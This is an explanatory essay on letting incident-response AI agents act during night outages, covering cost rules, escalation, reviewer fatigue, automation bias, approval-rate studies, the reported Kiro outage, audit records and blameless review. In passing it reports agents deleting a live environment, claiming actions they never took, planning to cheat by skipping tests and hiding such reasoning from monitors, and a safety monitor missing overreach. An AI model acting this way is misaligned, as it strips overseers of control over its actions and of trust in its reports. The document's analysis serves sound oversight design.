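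### Where the rule misleads

The company never knows *p* exactly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google distinguish an agent's observed precision, measured against imperfect records, from its true precision. The difference can reverse the decision. If a mistake costs $60,000, an agent that is right 90% of the time saves checkout an average of $4,350 per incident, but one that is right 80% of the time loses it $2,800. The company should therefore use the low end of the plausible range for *p*. If the agent had no failures in testing, the 3/*n* rule gives that figure.

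The rule also assumes that the woken engineer makes no mistakes, although people may judge badly just after waking. Suppose she has a probability *e* of making an equally costly mistake, whether or not the agent has acted first. The condition for acting becomes:

*p* × (*L* × (*T* − *t*) + *e* × *H*) > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If *e* is 5%, the *p* needed for a failover falls from 97.2% to 92.7%, so a rule that ignores human error makes the agent wait too often. A company that wants more autonomy could be tempted to assume a high *e*, so it should estimate *e* from its own incident records.

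The agent can also make mistakes on several services at once. Suppose it looks after ten services like checkout, is right 90% of the time, and each mistake costs $50,000. It then saves an average of $5,350 per incident, but if a broken monitoring feed misleads it about all ten services at once, the company loses $500,000 in one night. The agent's actions may also make each other worse, for example by shifting traffic onto the same spare machines, and then each mistake costs more than the company estimated. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list feedback loops and cascading failures among the risks of automated responses. A company can reduce this risk by limiting how many services the agent may change at once. If several services fail together, the agent should treat the failures as one incident and call a person.

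A page may go unanswered because the fault being escalated has also broken the paging tool, rather than because people are asleep. Malesevic and Heiser write in *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* that Google's agents must have defined backups, either automated or manual. For escalation, the backup could be a second paging service that runs on a different cloud.

Average loss is a poor guide to harms that the company couldn't survive. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss. The average loss is $5,000, but acting quickly saves about $11,500, so under the rule the agent should act. If the loss bankrupts the company, though, later savings can't make up for it. Showing that the failure rate is this low would also take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the calculation leaves out merchants' losses unless the company has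 to pay for them. The control plane therefore needs to enforce a ban on actions that could bankrupt the company, however confident the agent is and however long it has waited for an answer.

### Writing the default

Allowing an agent to act when nobody answers means approving that action in advance. The signed authorisation should therefore state what the agent may do in that case, with limits, an expiry date and a named approver, as for any other standing permission.

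Under the invented checkout authorisation, everything except a restart or a rollback needs approval. If nobody answers, the agent by default makes no further changes, keeps watching payments and keeps calling people. Unanswered requests must not count as permission, so an agent that has asked for a failover six times without a reply still may not carry it out.

The company should also write down what that default costs. If nobody answers and payments stay down until 08:00, the outage costs $145,000. The executive who decides that the agent may never fail over the database on its own should see that figure before an outage. She may then decide to pay for a longer on-call list.

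### What to hand over

The time a person needs depends partly on what the agent gives her. Suppose the agent rolled back the latest checkout release at 03:12, and the rollback made no difference. Whoever answers at 03:16 might see this.

| Part | Invented message |
|---|---|
| Actions taken | Rolled back the latest checkout release at 03:12. The rollback finished. No other changes. |
| Current state | 35% of payments are succeeding, the same as before the rollback. The standby database is 4 seconds behind. |
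| Evidence | Database connections reached their limit at 03:08, before payments began to fail. The cause of the extra connections is unknown. Links to the charts and logs. |
| Decision needed | Approve or refuse a failover to the standby. It could lose the last 4 seconds of payments, and a failover won't help if the extra connections move to the standby. |
| Time left | The database's disk will be full at about 03:45. The manager's phone rings at 03:20 unless someone decides before then. Without approval, the agent won't fail over. |

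The last row covers two deadlines, one set by the fault and one by the escalation policy. An engineer who knows only the escalation deadline might think she can safely let the alert pass to her manager.

Google's AI Alert is a good model for the evidence. In about two minutes, it searches monitoring data, logs, recent changes and the failing service's dependencies in parallel, and looks for similar past incidents. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the original data so the engineer can check them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that it concentrates on verifiable facts instead of speculative conclusions. This matters for a failover request because an engineer who sees only the agent's conclusion can't tell whether to trust it.

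When AI Operator can't diagnose an incident, or the incident falls outside its safe limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts the full history of its investigation to Google's incident system, so she doesn't have to start again. She can also comment on the agent's steps and redirect it. The full history is too much to read on a phone at 03:16, so a short message like the one above should come first, followed by the history. Google also requires its agents to be able to explain which options they rejected. At checkout, that could stop the engineer from spending five minutes, and $2,500, on a restart that the agent had already ruled out.

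Once she starts changing checkout, the agent is no longer authorised to change it, but it can keep collecting evidence. If she then calls in the database team, the agent should update the message with everything she has done, because a new responder who reads the 03:16 version could repeat a failover. Google has agents that write handover documents for when one engineer takes over from another during an incident.

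## When human approval is a real check

Suppose the on-call engineer at the invented company wakes at the first call, at 03:10. Two minutes later, her phone shows the agent's proposal to fail over the payment database, with a button to approve it. Pressing the button records a human decision, but it makes the failover safer only if she would have refused a bad proposal.

To do that she needs time, information, competence, the authority to refuse and an alternative to choose. The EU AI Act's oversight duty includes several of these. At 03:12 all of them are in doubt. Every minute she spends reading costs $500. She sees only the information the agent selected, and it is hard to look for what it left out on a phone. She may have restarted checkout many times but never failed over its database.

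She probably has the formal authority to refuse, but using it is risky. If she refuses and the agent was right, everyone will know in the morning what harm her refusal did, whereas if she approves a wrong failover, she can point to the agent's diagnosis. And if the only alternative is to leave payments failing, she hardly has a choice. The agent should offer at least one other step, such as limiting customers' retries while she calls the database team.

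### How good a reviewer has to be

Approving a proposal is quicker than investigating because the engineer skips most of the investigation. Suppose she approves the failover 12 minutes into the outage, instead of working out the fault herself and restoring payments after 25. As before, *p* is the chance that the agent is right, *L* the loss per minute, *T* her own recovery time and *H* the harm of a mistake. Let *a* be the minute at which she approves and *c* the share of wrong proposals she catches. Relying on the agent's proposal then beats investigating when:

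*p* × *L* × (*T* − *a*) > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) × *H*

If the agent is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.9 × $500 × 13, or $5,850. The right side is $40,000 × (1 − *c*), so she has to catch about 85% of the wrong failovers. (This assumes that she would make no such mistake on her own.)

The company gains from a restart even if the approver catches no mistakes, because a mistake adds only $2,500 in costs. It gains more by not asking for her approval. Whether it gains from a failover depends on the share of mistakes she catches.

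NHIMG's *Why do AI SRE agents still need human review?* recommends requiring approval for restarts as well, which is the more common advice. It argues that production debugging lacks the tests that show a coding agent whether its fix works, so a confident agent can follow a false lead. That is a good reason to want a check, but the reviewer lacks those tests too, and NHIMG offers no evidence of how often reviewers notice the false lead.

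### Deciding just after waking

Sleep inertia is grogginess and impaired thinking after waking. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, it tends to be more severe when people wake from deep sleep, after lost sleep, or between about 03:00 and 05:00.

The Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997) describes an experiment close to the engineer's situation. Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck woke 12 volunteers with a fire alarm twice in one night. Each time, the volunteers played a computer game in which they sent a truck and a helicopter to fight forest fires. Their score was the share of trees and houses that survived only because of them. In the first three minutes after waking from deep sleep, they managed 51% of their normal score. They stayed between 68% and 75% until the twelfth minute,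 then reached 96% in the next three.

If the engineer recovers at the same rate, she sees the button when she is at about her worst and is close to normal by 03:25. Delaying the button until then would cost $6,500, which may be worth paying before a decision that could lose $400,000. But results from 12 young volunteers playing a game are weak evidence for setting a delay.

*Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies for the European Union's aviation safety agency, which wanted to know how soon a resting pilot could take over. In 36 of the 45 studies that measured duration, the impairment after waking had gone within 35 minutes. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories, and only one tested decision-making. People's sense of their own alertness didn't clearly match their performance, so an engineer woken to approve an agent's action may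 still be impaired even if she says she feels awake. In one experiment, a burst of hard exercise made people feel less sleepy without improving their performance.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. In 20 of the 21 studies that compared speed with accuracy, speed suffered at least as much as accuracy, so the engineer may be slow rather than wrong. Sleepiness doesn't necessarily make people more suggestible, either. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) phoned 104 students and university staff, some between 2:30 and 4:00 a.m. and the rest at the same hours in the afternoon. Participants then estimated quantities or made offers, mostly after seeing a suggested number. Those woken at night were sleepier and reported less effort, but were swayed no more by the suggestions than the afternoon group was.

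A suggested height for Kilimanjaro is very different from a diagnosis with charts attached. Still, the suggested numbers influenced people who were wide awake, which is a reason not to blame every bad approval on the late hour.

### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

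An engineer can go through the same sequence in review mode. If a company tests its agent by reviewing its proposals for a month, and the proposals are good, the reviewers may also learn to agree with them by default.

The percentages don't apply directly to failover approvals. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and an agent with that record shouldn't be proposing failovers. Rarer mistakes might be harder to catch, because the reviewer stops expecting them. But the engineer can compare a proposal with live measurements, while the radiologists had only the image.

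How easily she can make that comparison matters a great deal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers.

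A well-written account of the agent's reasoning may help an engineer decide whether to approve an action less than one measurement that would look different if the agent were wrong. If the agent proposes a failover because the database has too many connections, that measurement could be where the extra connections come from. If the checkout program is opening them, it will probably open them on the standby too, and the failover won't solve the problem.

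Language models may make the bias worse, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible, because fluent writing can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but found no study that tested it directly. Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. An engineer who rejects correct proposals prolongs the outage without making anything safer.

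### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people respond to requests from a language-model agent, though they cover Claude Code, a coding agent, and not incident response. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

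A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Choosing automatic approval isn't necessarily careless either. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports, from another Anthropic study, that new users turn on full automatic approval about 20% of the time and users with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. According to the study's text, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the shift may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

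According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving each step. That is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent during the day, but it doesn't work when a company's engineers are asleep.

Anthropic also measured a more useful number, the share of dangerous requests that people approve. A research vendor ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's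 actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. Having a person review what auto mode let through would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. An on-call engineer knows her service, sees few requests in a night and has to deal with the outcome, but she is also half asleep and under pressure to approve. Her catch rate therefore can't be inferred from the 13.6%. But that figure is so far below the 85% she would need for failovers that her company should have evidence she does better before relying on her.

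Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence, because a model graded the sessions and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice fits its results if reviewing means working out what a command will affect, which few of the testers can have done.

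### Lost practice

To catch most wrong failovers, an engineer must be good at diagnosing outages, but she loses practice when an agent handles the routine outages. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Operators who seldom control the process by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. They also need time to work out what state the process is in.

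Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more factors, nobody can fully check its decisions as it makes them. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators learn little on the job. If the checkout agent resolves nine outages in ten, an engineer who used to handle 20 a year now handles only the two that the agent couldn't resolve.

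Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google take the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to design the agents' limits and curate the data for testing them. They argue that reviewing a fast-growing volume of code line by line would lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping, so people should instead review designs, intentions and policies before the software does the work. This view has much in its favour, because a well-designed limit prevents a whole class of mistakes every night, including nights when a well-practised responder is off duty.

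But Google still needs engineers for the incidents that AI Operator hands over, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect them to concentrate on novel and complex problems. Engineers also need to know how systems fail to design good limits, and they have largely learned this by repairing them. The Golden data come partly from what on-call engineers did in past incidents, so the supply may shrink as agents take over. Reviewing the agents' incidents may preserve some of this knowledge, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no evidence that it does. A company the size of the invented one, without Google's tools to fall back on, should have its engineers design the limits and keep practising repairs.

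### The moral crumple zone

An engineer who lacks the time, information or practice to assess an action can still be logged as its approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

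One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that blaming the pilots obscures how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the situation. At the checkout company, the log might show that the engineer approved a failover at 03:13, but probably not that she had been awake for three minutes and had no other option on her screen.

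There is still a serious case for keeping a named person who must answer to anyone harmed. A merchant who loses a night's sales can't hold a model to account. If everyone at the company can blame the software, nobody has to explain what happened, and the company has less reason to be careful next time.

This argument doesn't require that person to be the engineer. The head of payments engineering had weeks to decide what the agent could do and could have demanded more tests or refused to sign. If she or her superiors chose an approval step they knew rarely caught anything, they should answer for its failure. The engineer should answer for what she could control, such as ignoring a clear warning on the screen.

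### Making approval count

| Remedy | What it improves | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions | Attention, because the engineer judges one plan instead of many commands | A long plan can hide a bad step |
| Approval by type in working hours | Time, and access to colleagues and records | Nobody judges the particular case |
| Sampled review afterwards | Detection of repeated mistakes | Comes too late for the first one |
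| Independent checks | Consistency at any hour | May share the agent's blind spots |
| Practice drills | Competence | Cover only faults that someone thought of |
| Planted errors | Knowledge of the catch rate | Need many trials, some of them at night |

Some evidence supports asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, against 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, because many of the rejections are probably about preferences. At checkout, the engineer could approve a single plan to limit retries, fail over only if the standby is less than five seconds behind, and then stop.

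With approval by type, nobody has to make the decision while sleepy. That makes it the best choice for restarts, but the company has too few test results to extend it to failovers.

Independent checks need careful design. Google isolates the agent that writes code from the one that defines the tests or reviews the output. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence it. Inside Anthropic, it flagged commands that would have killed processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of those missed cases, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic concluded that the check could not replace careful human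 review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Google has its experts review a varied sample of incidents afterwards. A company with only a few incidents a month doesn't need to sample. The morning after an incident, when the outage is over and its engineers are awake, they can review everything the agent did.

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly take manual control, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible, though she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Once a month, engineers at the checkout company could diagnose a fault in a test copy of the service and see the agent's answer only after giving their own.

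Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether approval works. During a drill, the control plane would show the engineer a wrong proposal and carry out nothing, whichever button she pressed. By the 3/*n* rule, 20 planted errors caught in a row would support a catch rate of at least 85%. The drills should also include good proposals, because an engineer who refuses everything catches every error. Some drills should run at night, with the engineers' agreement and time off afterwards, since daytime results could overstate how well a tired reviewer does. If the team catches only six of the 20, the company should remove the approve button for failovers and have an engineer diagnose the fault and start the failover herself.

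## Records, reviews and responsibility inside the company

After an agent's change goes wrong, a company has to work out what happened before it can decide who should answer for it. Amazon and the *Financial Times* gave conflicting accounts of an outage in December 2025, partly because they were explaining different parts of it. The agent, Kiro, is a coding tool that Amazon sells and also uses itself, but it was changing a live system with an engineer's permissions, as an incident-response agent might.

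### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an interruption in part of mainland China affected Cost Explorer, a tool AWS customers use to track their cloud spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, carry out. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the newspaper's report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the program runs. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

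In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

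They also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then told the news site the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon doesn't dispute that there was a second incident, only where it happened.

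AWS reportedly wrote an internal review of the December outage, but outsiders can't read it. They have to decide whether to believe anonymous sources or AWS, which sells the tool in question.

### How both accounts can be true

Amazon's account explains why the system allowed the deletion, and the newspaper's sources explain why Kiro attempted it. If the sources are right about the deletion, the outage required both a user error and an agent error. A narrower role would have blocked the command, and even with the broad role, there would have been no outage that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair.

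Amazon is right that any tool with that role could have caused the outage, but some tools may be more likely to do so than others:

chance of an outage = chance of a destructive command × chance that the system allows it

If the role allows everything, the last term is 1. With invented rates of one destructive command per 10,000 changes for engineers and one per 1,000 for an agent, the agent would cause ten times as many outages per change through the same misconfigured role. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no mistake rates for work done with or without them.

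The term "user error" also doesn't identify the user. If Kiro showed the engineer the deletion and she approved it, she made a mistake. If someone had turned off the approval prompts, the person who allowed that setting is at least partly responsible. An administrator who had never met the engineer may have created the role. Amazon identified the control that failed, but not who set it up or whether Kiro requested approval before the deletion.

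### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" but has named only mandatory peer review for production access and, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, extra staff training. Peer review supplies the second approval that was missing in December, but how much it helps depends on what the reviewer sees. If a colleague approves the engineer's access before she starts work, he won't see a deletion that the agent chooses an hour later, so he would have to approve the change itself to catch it.

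Amazon presumably also corrected the misconfigured role. Amazon doesn't mention in its statements a separate identity for Kiro or a technical block on deleting environments. Either safeguard would work even when the reviewer is careless.

Amazon explained a later incident better. In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, which is separate from AWS, Amazon said one involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It acknowledged that its own systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, but NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews before each change. The denial and the report could both be true if the review rule covers every change, whether or not the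 engineer used AI.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for an outage can mean having caused the action, having set the agent's scope, having to explain what happened, or having to repair the damage. In the Kiro case, the newspaper's sources mostly described the cause, while Amazon described the agent's scope.

In the invented checkout case, the agent rolled back a release unrelated to the outage at 03:12. Suppose the on-call engineer slept through the call at 03:10, and the second responder answered at 03:16 and restored payments by 03:40, after the company had lost $15,000. Suppose also that the older release charged 40 customers twice because it couldn't read some of the newer one's order records.

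| Person or team | Caused the action | Set the scope | Must explain | Must repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | No | No | Why she missed the call | Any fault in her own paging setup |
| Service owner (the head of payments engineering) | Indirectly, by signing the permission | Yes | Why she allowed rollbacks under these conditions | The double charges and the rule that let them happen |
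| Platform team | Indirectly, by running the agent | Only by turning the signed limits into software | What the agent saw and which checks it passed | Faults in the agent or the control plane |
| Executive approver | Indirectly, by funding and permitting autonomy | Set the loss that the company would accept | Why the company took the risk | Provides money and staff |

When an agent chooses a rollback and the control plane carries it out, any account of the cause should include both, but a person has to answer for the rollback. The service owner should lead the explanation to the customer, because otherwise each team can explain its own part correctly and the customer still gets no answer.

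These assignments change with the facts. If the authorisation had limited rollbacks to releases under 24 hours old and the platform team had entered 48 hours by mistake, that team would answer for a rollback the document didn't allow. If the service owner had asked for more testing and the executive had overruled her, the executive should explain why.

### The engineer who was asleep

It is fair to hold someone accountable for an action if she could have affected it and had reason to know that she should. The engineer who was asleep at 03:12 meets neither condition. The agent didn't ask her, she hadn't signed its authorisation, and the company had designed the process to work without her.

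She can be accountable for her preparation, as far as her job gave her the time and authority for it. She should keep her phone on, make sure her access works, and know what the agent may do. If she had learned the week before that the older release couldn't read new orders and told nobody, she would share responsibility for the double charges. If she had reported it and the service owner hadn't changed the rule, the service owner would be responsible for the double charges.

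A ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep, because he chooses who keeps watch, gives the standing orders and decides when the crew must wake him. At checkout, the head of payments engineering made the equivalent decisions, not the on-call engineer. In a small company, the on-call engineer may also have signed the authorisation, and then she is accountable for the rollback because she signed.

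The five minutes lost to the missed call cost $2,500, but the call had no effect on the rollback, which the agent would have made anyway. At the companies incident.io studied, about one page in six goes past the first person, so the company should expect some missed calls. She is at fault only if she missed this one through carelessness, such as leaving her phone switched off.

### What the record has to contain

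The company can assign responsibility this precisely only if it saved the facts at the time. The record for the rollback might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The checkout agent's own account, no sub-agents | Did a person or an agent make the change? |
| Model and prompt version | Model 5.2, instructions 14, runbook 31 | Had the company tested this combination? |
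| Authorisation in force | Version 3, signed by the head of payments engineering, 41 days left | Who allowed this type of action? |
| Evidence seen | By 03:12: 35% of payments succeeding, latest release 9 hours old. At 03:14: database connections at their limit | What did the agent know when it acted? |
| Checks passed | Open incident, no other change under way, dry run, low risk score | Did the control plane apply the limits? |
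| Command | The exact request, with the program and both release numbers | What changed? |
| Result | Rollback finished at 03:13. At 03:15, still 35% succeeding | Did it help? |
| Pages sent | On-call engineer at 03:10, no answer. Second responder at 03:15, acknowledged at 03:16 | Who could have stepped in, and when? |

The times matter most in the evidence row because the agent read the database figures two minutes after it acted. Without the times, a reviewer might conclude that the agent acted despite already having data that showed the database was overloaded.

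*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Instructions that told the checkout agent to suspect recent releases first would be a system factor. A monitoring tool that returned the database figures late would be a contextual factor. If the agent misread figures it already had, that would be a cognitive error. Each type of cause needs a different fix. To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. The model developer holds some of this, so the company's own record may not be enough to show which kind of cause was responsible.

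*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, the series of steps that led to the failure. It also recommends recording where outside data came from and keeping a tamper-resistant history of changes to the agent's memory. If the checkout agent had saved a note in July that payment failures usually follow a bad release, a log that starts at 03:10 would not include it.

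The control plane should write the record and store it where the agent can't change it, since agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar rule at Google, where each agent's actions must leave a complete, immutable record under that agent's own identity. Such a record is harder to keep when an agent uses an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did. The record should leave out customers' card details. The company may need much of the rest for the incident reports that some laws require.

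Public collections of incidents are no substitute for a company's own records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events and found that general incident databases rarely record the mechanism behind a failure.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The next morning, someone could ask the agent why it rolled back the release. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the answer would be text written after the event, and a question such as "Why did you ignore the database?" would encourage an apology. The logs would also contain the real cause by then, so the agent could give a sensible explanation based on evidence it hadn't seen at 03:12.

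Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it can't include later facts. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour instead, so an agent may have had a bad reason that doesn't appear in the log.

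The company can use a replay to check what caused a mistake without asking the agent. It runs the same version of the agent many times on the saved evidence, then changes one item and repeats the runs. Suppose the agent chooses the rollback in 18 of 20 runs with the original evidence, but in only 2 of 20 when it gets the database figures at the start. The delay in getting the figures then probably explains the mistake. This works only while the company can still run the old model, which its vendor may withdraw.

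### Blameless review and its critics

A blameless review examines an incident without trying to find someone to punish. Amazon's version is called Correction of Error. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* recommends leaving out blame because the person who knows most about an incident often has the most to lose from the outcome, and she will disclose more if she won't be punished for honesty. Reviewers keep asking why each cause was possible, usually about five times. Each resulting task needs a priority, a named person and a due date.

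For the rollback, reviewers might first ask why payments kept failing after 03:13, then ask why again after each answer. Payments kept failing because the agent had reversed a harmless release and hadn't yet looked at the database. It hadn't looked because the runbook listed releases as the first check and the authorisation didn't require a database check. The service owner had approved this after tests in which a bad release was usually the cause. The reviewers have then traced the failure to a decision that people made weeks earlier and can change.

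The same guidance advises reviewers who find "human error" to ask why the error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* counts it as a common mistake to identify only human error, without any training or automation to prevent it. By that standard, Amazon's public explanation of the Kiro outage is incomplete. It cites "user error" and names the misconfigured role, but doesn't explain how the role came to be misconfigured. The internal review may explain that.

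Critics object that a review without blame can let the people who made the important decisions avoid responsibility. Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon cut staff, pushed the remaining engineers to use AI tools, and then blamed them for failing to supervise the tools. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use. Nobody has shown that this goal led to the December outage, but a review limited to the engineer and her permissions would not show whether it did.

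*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that a document for the review meeting on Amazon's March outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, so the reference may have been deleted because it was wrong. It would still have been better to leave it in and let the attendees correct it. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company has since revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

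Lorin Hochstein makes a different criticism in *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), on his blog Surfing Complexity. He thinks the name suggests that incidents come from errors, so reviewers find the errors, fix them and stop. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) highlights his point that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. The role in the Kiro case may have been such a defect, harmless until an agent used it. Reviewers should therefore ask what had kept the defect harmless, and whether giving agents access removes that protection elsewhere.

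A company can combine learning with accountability. The checkout company can promise not to punish honest mistakes and still require the service owner and the executive to explain their decisions in the review. Neither should chair the review. Deliberate misconduct, such as hiding a known fault, should be handled in a separate process so that the review doesn't become a disciplinary hearing.

### Suspension, retesting and a new signature

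The 03:12 rollback triggers none of the suspension rules in the invented authorisation, even though 40 customers paid twice. The company should add a rule for customer harm that the agent doesn't detect.

A suspension should cover every action that the same fault could affect. Here the agent misdiagnosed the outage, and the same mistake could lead it to restart the wrong program, so both rollbacks and restarts should go back to review mode. If the fault had been in the rollback command, the company could have suspended rollbacks alone. During the suspension, each outage that the agent would have fixed correctly costs the company $11,500 more, which is a good reason to set a deadline for the review. AWS gives 14 days as an example deadline for follow-up work.

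The service owner can then narrow the scope. The new rule might allow a rollback only if the database has spare connections and the older release can read every order made under the newer one. The control plane can check the first condition each time, and the checkout team can test the second before each release.

Before lifting the suspension, the company has to retest the agent on more than the incident that exposed the problem. The people who repair an agent can easily tune it to a case they know, so someone else should set aside test cases that the repairers haven't seen. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 5% with about 95% confidence. Runs from before the repair don't count. The service owner then signs again, and the executive should sign too if customers were harmed.

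The authorisation also expires after a model update, even if nothing has gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues note that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A customer can't rely on release notes to predict an update's effects, since even the developer may fail to predict them.

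The control plane should compare the agent's running version with the one in the authorisation, and put the agent in review mode if they differ. Google uses its nightly tests to decide whether to release new versions of its agents. The checkout company could likewise test a new model on saved incidents while the old one stays in service. If the vendor withdraws the old model before those tests are finished, the agent has to ask for approval until the service owner signs again, and the company needs enough people on call to answer its requests.

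## What regulators require of the company that runs the agent

A regulator normally holds the company, and sometimes its top managers, responsible for an agent's mistake. It may also want proof that the controls existed before the mistake. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with other technology in mind. The closest precedent is algorithmic trading, in which software has long sent orders to stock exchanges without a person approving each one.

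### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made millions of trades by accident and lost more than $460 million. The software was an ordinary program without AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

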